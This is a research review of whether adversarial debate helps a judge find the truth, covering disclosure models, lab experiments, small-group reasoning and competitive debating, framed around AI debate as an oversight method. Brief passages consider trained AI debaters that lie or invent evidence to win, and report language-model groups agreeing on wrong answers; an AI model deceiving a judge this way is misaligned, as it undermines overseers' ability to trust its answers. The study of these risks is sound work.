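Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party can withhold a fact but can't make one up, because the judge can verify whatever the parties report.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a used van is worth its asking price of $10,000, the average for vans of its age. A new engine adds $2,000 to this van's value, while some rust takes off $500, a worn gearbox $1,000 and a past crash $1,500. The van is therefore worth $9,000, and the right answer is no. The seller argues for yes and a rival dealer argues for no, and both have the van's full records.

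The seller shows the judge the receipt for the engine. The rival shows her the rust, the gearbox and the crash report. The judge adds up the four facts and arrives at $9,000. Neither party cares about the truth, and the judge doesn't need to know which facts to ask for. Hiding facts doesn't help the seller, because the side that would win if everything were known can reveal everything itself.

If the judge had heard only the seller and trusted him, she would have valued the van at $12,000. A suspicious judge who heard only the seller could still value it correctly. She would ask about rust and, if he said nothing, assume the worst rust a van can have, say $2,000 worth. A seller with only $500 worth would then do better to show it. The same goes for the gearbox and the crash, so only sellers with the worst defects stay silent, and the judge can infer those defects from their silence. Economists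 call this unravelling.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a judge may not need competition between the parties if she is sophisticated and knows what to ask. If either condition fails, competition alone may not be enough, since two dealers who both want to sell a car would hide that it had been in a crash. But when the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough, competition can make up for what the judge lacks.

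Real judges seem to need help. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which senders often withheld bad news and receivers stayed too optimistic about what they hadn't heard. In an experiment by Sheth (2021), described in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), senders who could not lie disclosed more when they had competitors. The receivers did better as a result, though some facts stayed hidden.

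### Removing one assumption at a time

Now suppose that either side can forge any document for free. The seller produces a clean accident record and the rival produces a crash report. The judge knows that each would have done this whatever the truth was, so she learns nothing. Albertazzi and colleagues study a similar game with two opposed senders and prove that, when lying is free, it has no equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player would gain by switching alone) in which the judge learns anything.

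Reports become informative again if lying costs the sender something. In the version Albertazzi and colleagues tested, senders see a number between −100 and 100, and the judge has to guess whether it is positive or negative. One sender gains 800 points if she guesses positive, but pays 8⅓ points for each unit by which he misreports the number. A lie of 96 units costs 800 points, which is all he could gain. If the judge believes only reports of 96 or more, fooling her about a negative number would cost him more than he gains. But if the number is 20, he still has to report 96 to be believed, which costs him 633 points.

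Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* applies the same idea to courts and regulators. Evidence can influence behaviour if the cost of producing it depends on what the party actually did. Sanchirico even argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best kind to rely on.

If nobody can forge facts but the rival has never seen the crash report, the judge hears about the engine, the rust and the gearbox, but not the crash. She values the van at $10,500 and wrongly says yes. This problem is probably less serious in AI debate than in court, because two copies of one system usually know the same things.

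A time limit can cause the same error, because short debates favour a side with one big fact over a side with several middling ones. If each side may show one fact, the seller picks the engine and the rival picks the crash, and the judge again arrives at $10,500. With two facts each, she arrives at $9,500, which is still wrong but gives the right verdict.

Finally, suppose the judge hears all four facts but thinks a repaired crash doesn't affect a van's value. She arrives at $10,500 again. More time or better access won't correct this, because she has already heard everything. The rival would have to convince her that crashes matter.

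### Who looks for the evidence

In the van example the facts were already on file, but often someone has to find them, and the judge can't see how hard anyone is looking. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) compared one neutral investigator with two advocates when pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a search for evidence on one side succeeds half the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or neither, the judge leaves things as they are. An investigator who searches for one side's evidence changes the outcome half the time. If he searches for both sides' evidence, he finds nothing a quarter of the time, evidence for both sides a quarter of the time, and evidence for exactly one side the other half. He changes the outcome no more often than before, so he does twice the work for no extra pay.

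An advocate who is paid only when her side wins has a clearer incentive to search. She never wins if she doesn't search, and if both advocates search, she wins a quarter of the time, when she finds something and her opponent doesn't. A large enough fee will therefore make both search. When searches succeed less than half the time, the judge could pay an investigator enough to look at both sides, but the investigator would cost more than the two advocates together.

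The result depends on how the judge rewards the two sides. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole let the judge commit in advance to paying by outcome. In Kartik and colleagues' own model, the experts care only about what the judge ends up believing. Each expert searches less when the other searches more, and the judge may do better with one biased expert than with two. Debate training commits to rewarding the winner, so it is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's case. But rewarding victory also gives debaters a reason to invent evidence if that takes less effort than finding it.

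### Rules for a debate with few arguments

In the van example, the time limit misled the judge partly because she took each fact at face value. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how much better she could do by choosing the rules carefully. In their model, a question has five aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters, and whoever has at least three should win. The debaters know everything and can't lie, but they can only raise points in their own favour, and the judge has time for just two arguments between them. The aspects can fall in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to the wrong verdict.

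In the first case, only one debater speaks. If any two points are enough for him to win, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each way of having exactly two points. She can do better by dividing the five aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two points from the same group. A debater with three points can always meet this requirement. Only four of the ten possible pairs fall within one group, so the judge makes four mistakes.

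If both debaters present one argument each at the same time, the best possible rule gives the wrong verdict in five of 32 cases. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule gives the wrong verdict in only three. Under this rule, the opening argument determines which replies can win. For example, if the first debater raises aspect 1, his opponent can win only by answering with aspect 2. Aspect 3 would be no weaker as evidence, but answering with it amounts to admitting that aspect 2 favours the first debater.

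People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv how they would answer an opponent's evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students could show that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Mexico City or Brussels, but had time for only one. Half chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. But suppose a crude rule of this kind requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city elsewhere with another city elsewhere. That rule leads to seven mistakes, more than the best rule that lets only one debater speak.

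The judge's reading of the arguments matters as much as the order of speaking. In the same format of one argument and one reply, Glazer and Rubinstein found another equilibrium with seven mistakes. In it, each debater raises the next point in his favour, and the judge draws conclusions from any points the debater skipped.

A different change of rules cuts the number of mistakes from three to zero, without making the debaters any more honest or skilled. The first debater names three aspects that he says favour him, and the opponent wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. If the first debater really has three, he names them and wins. Otherwise, at least one of his claims is false, and the opponent proves it. The judge has to check only one point. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this rule but set it aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. The rule is a small version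 of the debate Irving and colleagues want, in which refuting one claim is enough to win.

### Feature debate

The example of the ten coin tosses came from a model that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate. In its general form, each fact is a feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity *f* that depends on the features. The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then reveal *N* features each, and the judge ends with an estimate *f̂*. The first debater's score is

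|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second debater's is the same number with the opposite sign. Each therefore wants the estimate to end up near his own answer and far from the other's.

When *f* depends on more than *N* features, so that neither debater can reveal them all, the judge's final estimate may depend on who speaks last. If the estimate is 0.3 when one debater speaks last and 0.7 when the other does, every answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally good for the debaters, whether or not it is true. The truth must be at least 0.2 away from one of those ends, so the debate can be wrong by at least that much. This is why Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning.

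The worst questions on average are ones where any single feature can reverse the answer, such as whether an odd number of fair coins came up heads. A judge who hasn't seen all the coins can only say 50%. If there is one more coin than each debater has turns, both debaters do best by answering 50%, although the true answer is always 0% or 100%.

Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a judge starts with even odds on a claim. One argument for the claim multiplies the odds by eight, and four arguments against it each divide them by three. The correct odds are 8 to 81, or a 9% chance that the claim is true. If each side gets one turn, the judge hears the strongest argument from each and puts the chance at 73%. After two turns she puts it at 47%, which already leans the right way, and after three at 23%. After four turns she has heard all the arguments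 and reaches the correct 9%.

If the debaters use their strongest arguments first, no unheard argument can be stronger than the last one the judge heard from the same side. If she also knows how many arguments exist, she can work out the most that the unheard ones could change.

Kovařík and Carey found another favourable case, in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If *L* is the most that *f* can vary, the error after *N* turns each is at most *L*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. This bound is about 3% of *L* after 25 turns each and 0.1% after 100.

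These guarantees hold only if the judge starts with the right probabilities. If the judge in the example with independent evidence had started at ten to one in favour of the false claim, she would still give that claim about a 50% chance of being true after hearing all five arguments. Kovařík and Carey warn that with a biased judge, failures they had shown only in the worst cases might become normal.

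### Laboratory games

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested with 249 students whether people can extract the truth from two biased experts when it is theoretically possible. Each round, two experts saw the correct point on each of two circles and recommended a point on each to a judge. The circles were marked off in degrees, giving 129,600 possible combinations. The judge earned more the closer she came to the correct points. The experts wanted her to miss in particular directions, and she knew this.

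In the easiest version, each expert was unbiased about one of the circles, so the judge could follow a different expert on each. On a scale where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is exactly right, judges scored 77% in the last five rounds and found the exact answer in 58 of 240 choices. Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that both experts were biased about both circles. Judges could still work out the truth in theory, but their scores fell to 56% with a partial rotation and 39% with a full one, and only one choice in 665 was exactly right.

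An example shows what the judges missed. Suppose the correct point is 100° on the first circle and 200° on the second. One expert wants the first estimate too low and the second too high, and exaggerates by 60° on both, recommending 40° and 260°. The other wants both too high and exaggerates by 40°, recommending 140° and 240°. The average recommendation on the second circle is 250°, and a judge can't tell from that circle alone how much to subtract. But on the first circle the experts exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 100° gap between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations. Half of that gap, 50°, is their average exaggeration, and subtracting it from 250° gives the correct point on the second circle, 200°.

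With the full rotation, judges on average subtracted a fixed amount of about 29° and barely reacted to the gap on the other circle. They allowed for bias fairly sensibly within one circle. The experts' erratic exaggerations explain at most half of the lost accuracy, and Vespa and Wilson attribute most of the rest to judges treating the circles as separate problems. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever frames the questions could help by asking each expert a question in which that expert has no stake.

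Albertazzi and colleagues measured the effect of an opponent directly. Their 192 students at the University of Trento played the game with a hidden number and costly lies for 30 rounds. Some judges heard one sender and others heard two with opposite interests. The second sender barely improved accuracy. Judges were wrong 27.8% of the time with one sender and 26.0% with two. When both senders reported the same sign, judges followed them about 98% of the time. When the reports conflicted, judges chose each answer about half the time, as if they were ignoring the reports. The two senders together spent about twice as much on lies as the single sender.

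Practice may make this worse. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private biases send messages to a judge at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, though less than was in their interest. Over time they exaggerated more and communication broke down, so an experiment that stopped early would have made competition look better than it was.

Some experiments are more encouraging. Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that judges identified the truth significantly more often with two senders than with one. But their game had only four possible answers, and each sender shared an interest with the judge on part of the question, so it resembled the easiest version of Vespa and Wilson's game. Sheth's result also fits the formal models, because the senders in that experiment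 couldn't lie.

In most of these games the senders reported at the same time, so neither could answer the other, which makes the games closer to double consultancy than to debate. The senders also sent points or numbers rather than arguments. Minozzi and Woon (2024) suspect in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* that such narrow formats may encourage exaggeration. The games are therefore better evidence of how judges handle conflicting testimony than of whether rebuttal would help them.

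### Where the three views disagree

The optimistic view is right only if judges recognise a correct argument when they hear one. Mercier and Sperber think they mostly do, while the pessimists expect them to fail when the argument is long or unfamiliar. On the third view, their success depends on whether they can check the step in dispute. Vespa and Wilson's judges had all the information they needed but didn't put it together, so hearing every relevant fact may not be enough. If the third view is right, the honest side should do well mainly when the dispute comes down to a single point, whereas the optimists would expect it to do well even when the judge has to combine several.

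The formal models mostly leave out skill because they assume debaters play perfectly. If skill helps a true case and a false one equally, the skills of evenly matched debaters cancel out and the outcome depends on the evidence. If skill helps the false case more, judges will make more mistakes as both debaters improve. We therefore need to know how the honest side's win rate changes as both debaters improve, not just how often the better speaker wins.

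In feature debate, a prior belief is only a starting point, which enough evidence will overcome. But the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues suggests that people also give less weight to evidence they dislike. Suppose the judge who started with even odds and heard all five arguments counts each of the four against the claim as 1.5 to one instead of three to one. She would then think the false claim is 61% likely. The debaters would need to change how she weighs evidence, and more facts might not do that.

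What deters debaters from lying may matter most for AI. Irving and colleagues expect lying to hurt a debater's chances because an opponent can expose the lie. People may also lie less because they feel bad about it. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) found that reluctance to lie and deceive left people better off overall, whereas competition between senders did not. Competing senders lied a great deal, and receivers failed to notice. These senders were selling different products rather than disputing one fact, so the result applies only loosely to debate. The reluctance to lie may also be fragile. When Minozzi and Woon (2013) described a similar game in political language, players at first exaggerated more in line with their biases than players who read neutral instructions. If honest people win debates because their opponents are reluctant to lie, a system trained only to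 win may not share that reluctance. The honest side's advantage should survive training if it comes from lies contradicting facts the judge can check.

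## Small groups: does the member with the right answer convince the others?

If people recognise a correct argument when they hear one, someone who has solved a puzzle should be able to convince others who haven't. Psychologists have tested this by giving people puzzles with known answers, first alone and then in small groups.

### The four cards

Many of these studies use the Wason selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. A common answer is A and 4, but the correct one is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

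In a study by Moshman and Geil (1998), only 10 to 20% of people solved the task alone, but 70 to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups. Other studies found smaller but still large improvements. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, mention increases from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

The presence of members who already knew the answer probably doesn't fully explain Moshman and Geil's result. If 20% of people can solve the task alone, a random group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one solver. If only 10% can, the chance is 41%. Even if solvers always convinced everyone else, fewer than 70% of such groups would succeed. Some of Moshman and Geil's groups also found the answer although none of their members had it at the start.

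The same thing happened online. In *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) had 500 groups of about three people, mostly paid crowd workers, discuss the task in a chat box. The share of participants with the right answer rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% after it. In a pilot with volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. Of the groups that ended with the correct answer, 43.8% had no member who started with it. Discussion therefore helps people find answers as well as pass them on. Only the passing on resembles debate, where the debaters are supposed to know more than the judge from the start.

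Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 of these groups. Members became more accurate on average in 41 groups and less accurate in 4. But of the 24 groups that reached full agreement, 13 agreed on incorrect cards and 11 on the correct ones. Few groups agreed partly because about a fifth of the participants never wrote anything, and a silent member's earlier answer could prevent full agreement. Of the 45 groups where everyone wrote something, about half reached full agreement.

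Shao then replaced each person with a language model that started from that person's first answer. With the model in its reasoning mode, 96% of the groups agreed and 84% agreed on the right cards. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The new wording made the rule less natural, which may explain some of the errors. Still, the models agreed almost every time whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

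### A single written argument

In a group, people may follow the majority or whoever sounds sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), first removed these influences by using printed arguments. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

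After answering, each student read an earlier participant's argument, which contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 of them (45%) switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched.

In the second experiment, 215 people worked on a harder problem online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

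Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had solved the problem switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

People who were surest of the wrong answer weren't harder to convince. Trouche and colleagues split everyone who had the wrong answer into a more confident and a less confident half. In the more confident half 42% switched, compared with 36% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. This is surprising because many were extremely confident. On the confidence scale, 35% of those with the wrong answer chose "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about", more than chose any other option.

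The participants could have accepted the argument because it sounded good, without following it. To check, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer to this question does depend on whether Linda is married, so the argument that had persuaded people before is wrong. Only one of the 26 people with the correct answer was persuaded by it.

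Another 60 people read one argument for each answer to the original question. This resembles double consultancy, since neither side could reply to the other. Of the 55 people whom Trouche and colleagues analysed, five (9%) were right before reading the arguments and 26 (47%) were right afterwards. If these had been debates, the honest side would still have lost slightly more than half of them.

These results support the optimistic view, but the people who argued for wrong answers believed them, and none had tried out dozens of false arguments to find the most persuasive. Someone who says the ball costs 5 cents may well have thought of 10 cents first and rejected it, in which case an argument for 10 cents offers nothing new. A trained debater might find a false argument that the listener has never considered.

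Even good arguments left many readers unconvinced. Trouche and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen arguments for the right answer, and between 33% and 63% of readers switched, depending on the argument. In a real exchange, the person making the argument can try again if the first attempt fails.

### Being right and being sure

Trouche and colleagues next put 98 Swiss students into groups of three to five to discuss the problem about Paul and Linda. Only 22% had solved it alone, but 63% had after the discussion. Eleven of the groups they analysed had at least one member who started with the right answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of these, a single person convinced everyone else, although the others had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

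Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. That group argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since a widower might be neither. The objection is reasonable, but a dispute like this over a word's meaning can keep a correct argument from winning.

In four of the eleven successful groups, the most confident member didn't have the right answer. Afterwards, everyone worked alone on two new problems with a similar structure, including one whose answer really couldn't be determined. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 may have gone along without fully understanding the argument, or found it hard to apply to a new case.

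People can agree with a group's answer without being convinced by it. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, a small study that used a question about stabilising the climate, 65% of pairs gave the right answer together. When the experimenters then asked each member what they would have answered on their own, 52.5% gave the right answer, the same share as before the discussion. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason to record people's private answers as well as the group's.

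Confidence played a larger role in other experiments. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs adopted that member's answer. When the more confident member was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that confidence affected what people preferred during the discussion more than correctness did, partly because some people who alone had the right answer weren't sure of it and kept quiet.

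Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it, because someone who picks the right answer from a list may have guessed and so be unable to explain it. This is a fair way to test whether listeners recognise good arguments, but it leaves out people who are right and can't say why, and such people also lose arguments outside experiments.

The clearest failure in their own work came from an experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. The third problem was to work out the profit of a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector makes €20, but many people say €10. On this problem, only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member got it right, and confidence mattered more.

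The children who got €20 had added up what the collector paid and received. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children couldn't explain what was wrong with €10. That mistake comes from treating a purchase as a loss. Buying back a stamp for €80 just after selling it for €70 feels like losing €10, which seems to cancel the first profit. In an earlier study, the share of undergraduates who gave the wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the collector traded two different objects. An honest debater may face the same problem, because a proof of the right answer may not persuade a judge who still finds the wrong one natural.

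### What makes an answer demonstrable

Psychologists call the degree to which someone with the right answer can show others that it is right its demonstrability. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) gave four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer, which Levine and Smith, in *Group Cognition*, summarise:

1. The group agrees on a system for finding the answer, such as arithmetic.
2. There is enough information to work out the answer within that system.
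3. At least one member knows the answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it. (Laughlin and Ellis add that this member needs enough time.)
4. The others can recognise the correct answer when someone presents it.

When the answer is obvious once someone points it out, as in many algebra problems, one correct member is usually enough for the group to succeed, a pattern called "truth wins". For vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, the group usually needs two correct members, a pattern called "truth-supported wins". If each of five members has a 20% chance of being right, the group succeeds 67% of the time when one correct member is enough, but 26% of the time when it takes two.

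The need for a second supporter is a problem for debate, because the judge hears only one advocate for each answer. In a group, someone who can't check a word's meaning may reasonably trust two people more than one.

On questions without a demonstrable answer, such as many jury decisions, the larger faction usually wins. Within one task, the larger faction can prevail at some points and the right answer at others. In experiments by Laughlin, groups see playing cards that fit a secret rule, such as "diamonds", and suggest further cards to test their guesses. When several guesses fit the cards so far, groups often test the one with the most supporters. But new cards can rule out only wrong guesses, so the right guess usually prevails once someone has suggested it.

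Even logic problems can fail to meet the fourth condition. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), asked 115 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. In groups of four or five, the students gave the correct answer 78% of the time. But when only one member had been right beforehand, the group was right 27% of the time.

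Massolo and Traversi still conclude that "truth wins" describes these groups best, because it fits 79% of the groups' answers, compared with 69% for majority rule. But both rules predict the same answer whenever most members are already right. Groups with only one correct member are a better test, and they usually gave the wrong answer. Since there were only two possible answers, some of those correct members may have been right by luck.

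Most of these failures came from an argument that was invalid but had a believable conclusion. In an example of this type from Massolo and colleagues, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses. The conclusion, that some writers aren't famous women, is true but doesn't follow. The premises show only that some famous women aren't writers.

In a larger experiment with 239 students, Massolo and colleagues found that groups judged such arguments correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 61% for individuals. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that some wolves fly, judging them correctly 69% of the time compared with 53%. Groups had more trouble finding the flaw in an argument whose conclusion they all believed than following a valid argument to a conclusion they knew was false, probably because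 nobody had a reason to look for the flaw, as one side in a debate does.

Massolo and Traversi also gave arguments about abortion to 111 students, 92% of whom supported abortion rights. They conclude that the majority mattered more than the truth on this topic, perhaps because students defended their political side. The evidence for this is weak, because a single correct member won over the group in 7 of 17 cases (41%), a higher rate than the 27% with uncontroversial arguments.

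### Facts that only one member knows

In the puzzles so far, everyone had the same information. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied groups whose members knew different things. In these "hidden profile" experiments, the facts together support one option, but each member's share of them supports a different option.

Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. Anna has six strengths, but each person knows about a different two of them. Ben has four strengths, and everyone knows about all four. Each person therefore prefers Ben, by four strengths to two. If they shared everything they knew, they would see that Anna is better, by six strengths to four.

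Groups usually fail to pool facts that only one member knows, partly because those facts are less likely to come up. In a group of three, if each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, someone will mention a fact that all three know 66% of the time, but a fact that only one knows just 30% of the time. Levine and Smith add that groups also repeat familiar facts more often after someone has mentioned them. People trust such facts more because others can confirm them, and they think better of members who bring them up.

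In a meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Levine and Smith list several things that help, including longer discussions, telling members who is an expert on what, and having the leader repeat facts that only one person knew. Telling the group that the problem has a demonstrably correct answer also helps.

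Debate removes one cause of these failures. In the example, nobody sets out to argue for Anna because everyone prefers Ben. A debater assigned to Anna would look for her strengths and mention all of them. But the judge may still give less weight to a fact that only one debater vouches for, and only an honest opponent has a reason to confirm it.

### From a group to a judge

Members of a group notice when someone who disagreed gives in. A debate judge can't count on this signal, because debaters are rewarded for winning and have no reason to give in.

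In other ways, a judge's position is easier than a group member's. The judge doesn't have to reach agreement with anyone or defend an earlier answer in front of others. A shy person with the right answer might keep quiet in a group, but each debater has to speak. Debate also guarantees disagreement, which the groups with believable conclusions seem to have lacked.

Assigned disagreement may be less effective than sincere disagreement, though. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups with real disagreement searched for information in a more balanced way than groups with a devil's advocate. Neither result shows that an assigned advocate for the truth would lose. Listeners may take a devil's advocate less seriously because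 they know the role is assigned, but a debate judge who doesn't know which side is sincere would have to discount both equally.

People can also learn the right answer without a shared goal. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) found that people working on the Wason task learned as much in competitive auctions, where their interests conflicted, as in ordinary discussion groups. But the bidders could presumably still benefit from working out the answer, whereas a dishonest debater benefits only if the judge gets it wrong.

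## Contest and public debates: does the better speaker beat the better case?

People in the puzzle experiments mostly argued for answers they believed, and few were trained in argument. Competitive debaters practise for years, argue whichever side the organisers give them and badly want to win. Their debates are therefore a good place to look for cases where skill outweighs merit.

### How British Parliamentary debating works

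Many international university tournaments use British Parliamentary rules. Each debate has four teams of two. Two teams form the government, which supports the motion, and two form the opposition. Each speaker has seven minutes, and opponents can interrupt with short questions or objections. The organisers assign sides at random and announce the motion 15 minutes before the start. Each team prepares alone, without the internet. The judges rank the teams from first to fourth, so a team also competes against the other team on its side.

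Judges are supposed to reward persuasion, which the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* defines by how many plausible reasons a team gives and how clearly and forcefully it explains them. Style counts only if it helps to convey a reason. Teams get no extra credit for being clever or original, or for listing many facts.

Judges have to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would, so they set aside their own expertise and give at least some credit to any claim that isn't wildly implausible, unless another team rebuts it. An economist who hears a plausible but false claim about inflation should therefore give it as much credit as a true one if nobody challenges it. This convention puts an expert in roughly the position of a judge in an AI debate.

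### Why tournament results cannot settle the question

Assigning sides at random helps researchers, because strong teams are then no more likely than weak ones to argue the right side. But organisers also try to choose motions that either side can win. The World Universities Debating Championships manual advises them to check that a motion is balanced at every skill level in the tournament, since one that is fair for novices can still favour one side among experts.

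If organisers balanced their motions perfectly, each side would win half the time however much truth helped. Suppose the right side wins 70% of debates on questions with a clear answer. Organisers would notice that those motions were lopsided and stop using them. They would keep the motions on which the truth is unclear or gives little help, so the results would show no advantage for truth even though it helps on clear questions.

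Most motions, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, have no known answer anyway.

Still, organisers sometimes misjudge a motion, and then the side a team argues matters a great deal. In *Monash Debating Review* (2014), Joshua Taylor and Gemma Buckley describe a knock-out round at the World Championships in Chennai on the motion that Japan should shame its Second World War soldiers, even those who had committed no war crimes. Six of the nine highest-ranked teams went out. Taylor and Buckley say that opposition teams overwhelmingly advanced whatever their ranking, and conclude that the motion was far harder for the government.

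Two of the four teams in each room advance. If each of the top nine teams had a 70% chance of advancing, six or more would be eliminated only about one time in 40. But Taylor and Buckley picked this round because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often an easy case beats a skilled team. It also doesn't show that the easier case was the true one, since an audience may just dislike the idea of shaming people who did nothing wrong.

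Taylor and Buckley want judges to allow for how hard each team's task was, as diving judges do for the difficulty of a dive. That might make the sport fairer, but it would make the results even less informative about truth, because a team that defended a false claim well would get extra credit for the difficulty of defending it.

There is also good evidence that skill matters. Judges rank the teams and give each speaker a mark. *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments* used data from 337 tournaments between 2020 and 2024, and found that teams' total marks in the early rounds predicted knock-out results better than their wins and losses did. Motions and sides change from round to round, so the marks must reflect something lasting about the speakers, though part of it could be their reputation with judges.

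### Do expert judges reward the same things as everyone else?

Debaters might win by mastering conventions that only other debaters value. Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon tested this at an elite tournament in 2014 and reported the results in *Monash Debating Review*. They recruited 40 university staff, academics and strong students who had never taken part in competitive debating, and instructed them for about half an hour. The recruits sat in panels of three, watched the same 20 debates as the expert panels and ranked the teams separately. All the judges wrote down their own rankings before discussing them.

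One can compare two rankings of four teams by counting how many of the six pairs of teams they put in a different order. Lay and expert panels disagreed about at most one pair in 44% of cases and about two pairs in another 28%. They never disagreed about five or six. Their rankings therefore differed by two pairs or fewer in 72% of cases, while two random rankings would do so 38% of the time.

The experts agreed with each other less than Barnes and McPartlon had expected. Barnes and McPartlon's figures imply that before discussion, two experts on a panel agreed about which of two teams was better 67% of the time. Two lay judges agreed 64% of the time, and random guesses would agree 50% of the time. The gap between experts and lay judges could be due to chance. The three experts did not all start with the same ranking in any of the debates.

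Because of these disagreements, the lay panels would have sent only two of the four finalists to the final, and the other two would have finished eighth and ninth out of 16. But lay panels differed from expert panels slightly less than individual experts on the same panel differed from one another. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the difficulty of ranking close debates, and little from tastes that experts have acquired.

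The lay judges had instructions to ignore their own opinions and decide what would persuade a rational, educated listener, so they weren't a random audience. Because the teams competed under code names, the lay judges didn't know who the famous debaters were, though most of the experts probably did. Reputation is therefore unlikely to explain why the two groups mostly agreed.

Suppose one team in each pair is more persuasive, and experts make independent mistakes about which. Agreement of 67% would then mean that each expert picks the more persuasive team 79% of the time, and a majority of three would pick it 89% of the time. A panel can therefore correct much of its members' random error, but not the errors they share.

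Barnes and McPartlon found that the opposition team that speaks last tended to do better than average, and the government team that opens the debate tended to do worse. Results from earlier years and from the championships in Chennai followed the same pattern. It was even stronger among lay judges, so debating habits probably didn't create it. The last team may argue better because it hears everyone else first, while the opening team has the least time to think. But if judges favor the last team because they remember the end of a debate best, adding more judges won't correct the bias.

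### Judges from home

Shared background may also bias a panel. In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien examined knock-out rounds at the World Championships in Manila and Berlin. Some panels had at least two judges from one team's region and none from another's. In those rooms, 64% of the teams with judges from their own region advanced, compared with 20% of the teams without any. Half the teams in each room advance, so both figures should have been near 50% if the judges' regions made no difference.

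In Berlin, teams with two experienced home judges advanced exactly as often as opponents with one. If judges were deliberately favouring teams from home, a second home judge would have helped, because the two could outvote a colleague. Falkenstien thinks a team suffers when nobody on the panel finds its style and arguments familiar enough to speak up for it during the discussion.

Alternatively, the strongest regions may produce both the best teams and the most judges. Falkenstien rejects this partly because low-ranked teams also did better with a home judge, advancing 40% of the time compared with 25% without one. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence. The samples are small throughout, and the main comparison covers only 50 teams.

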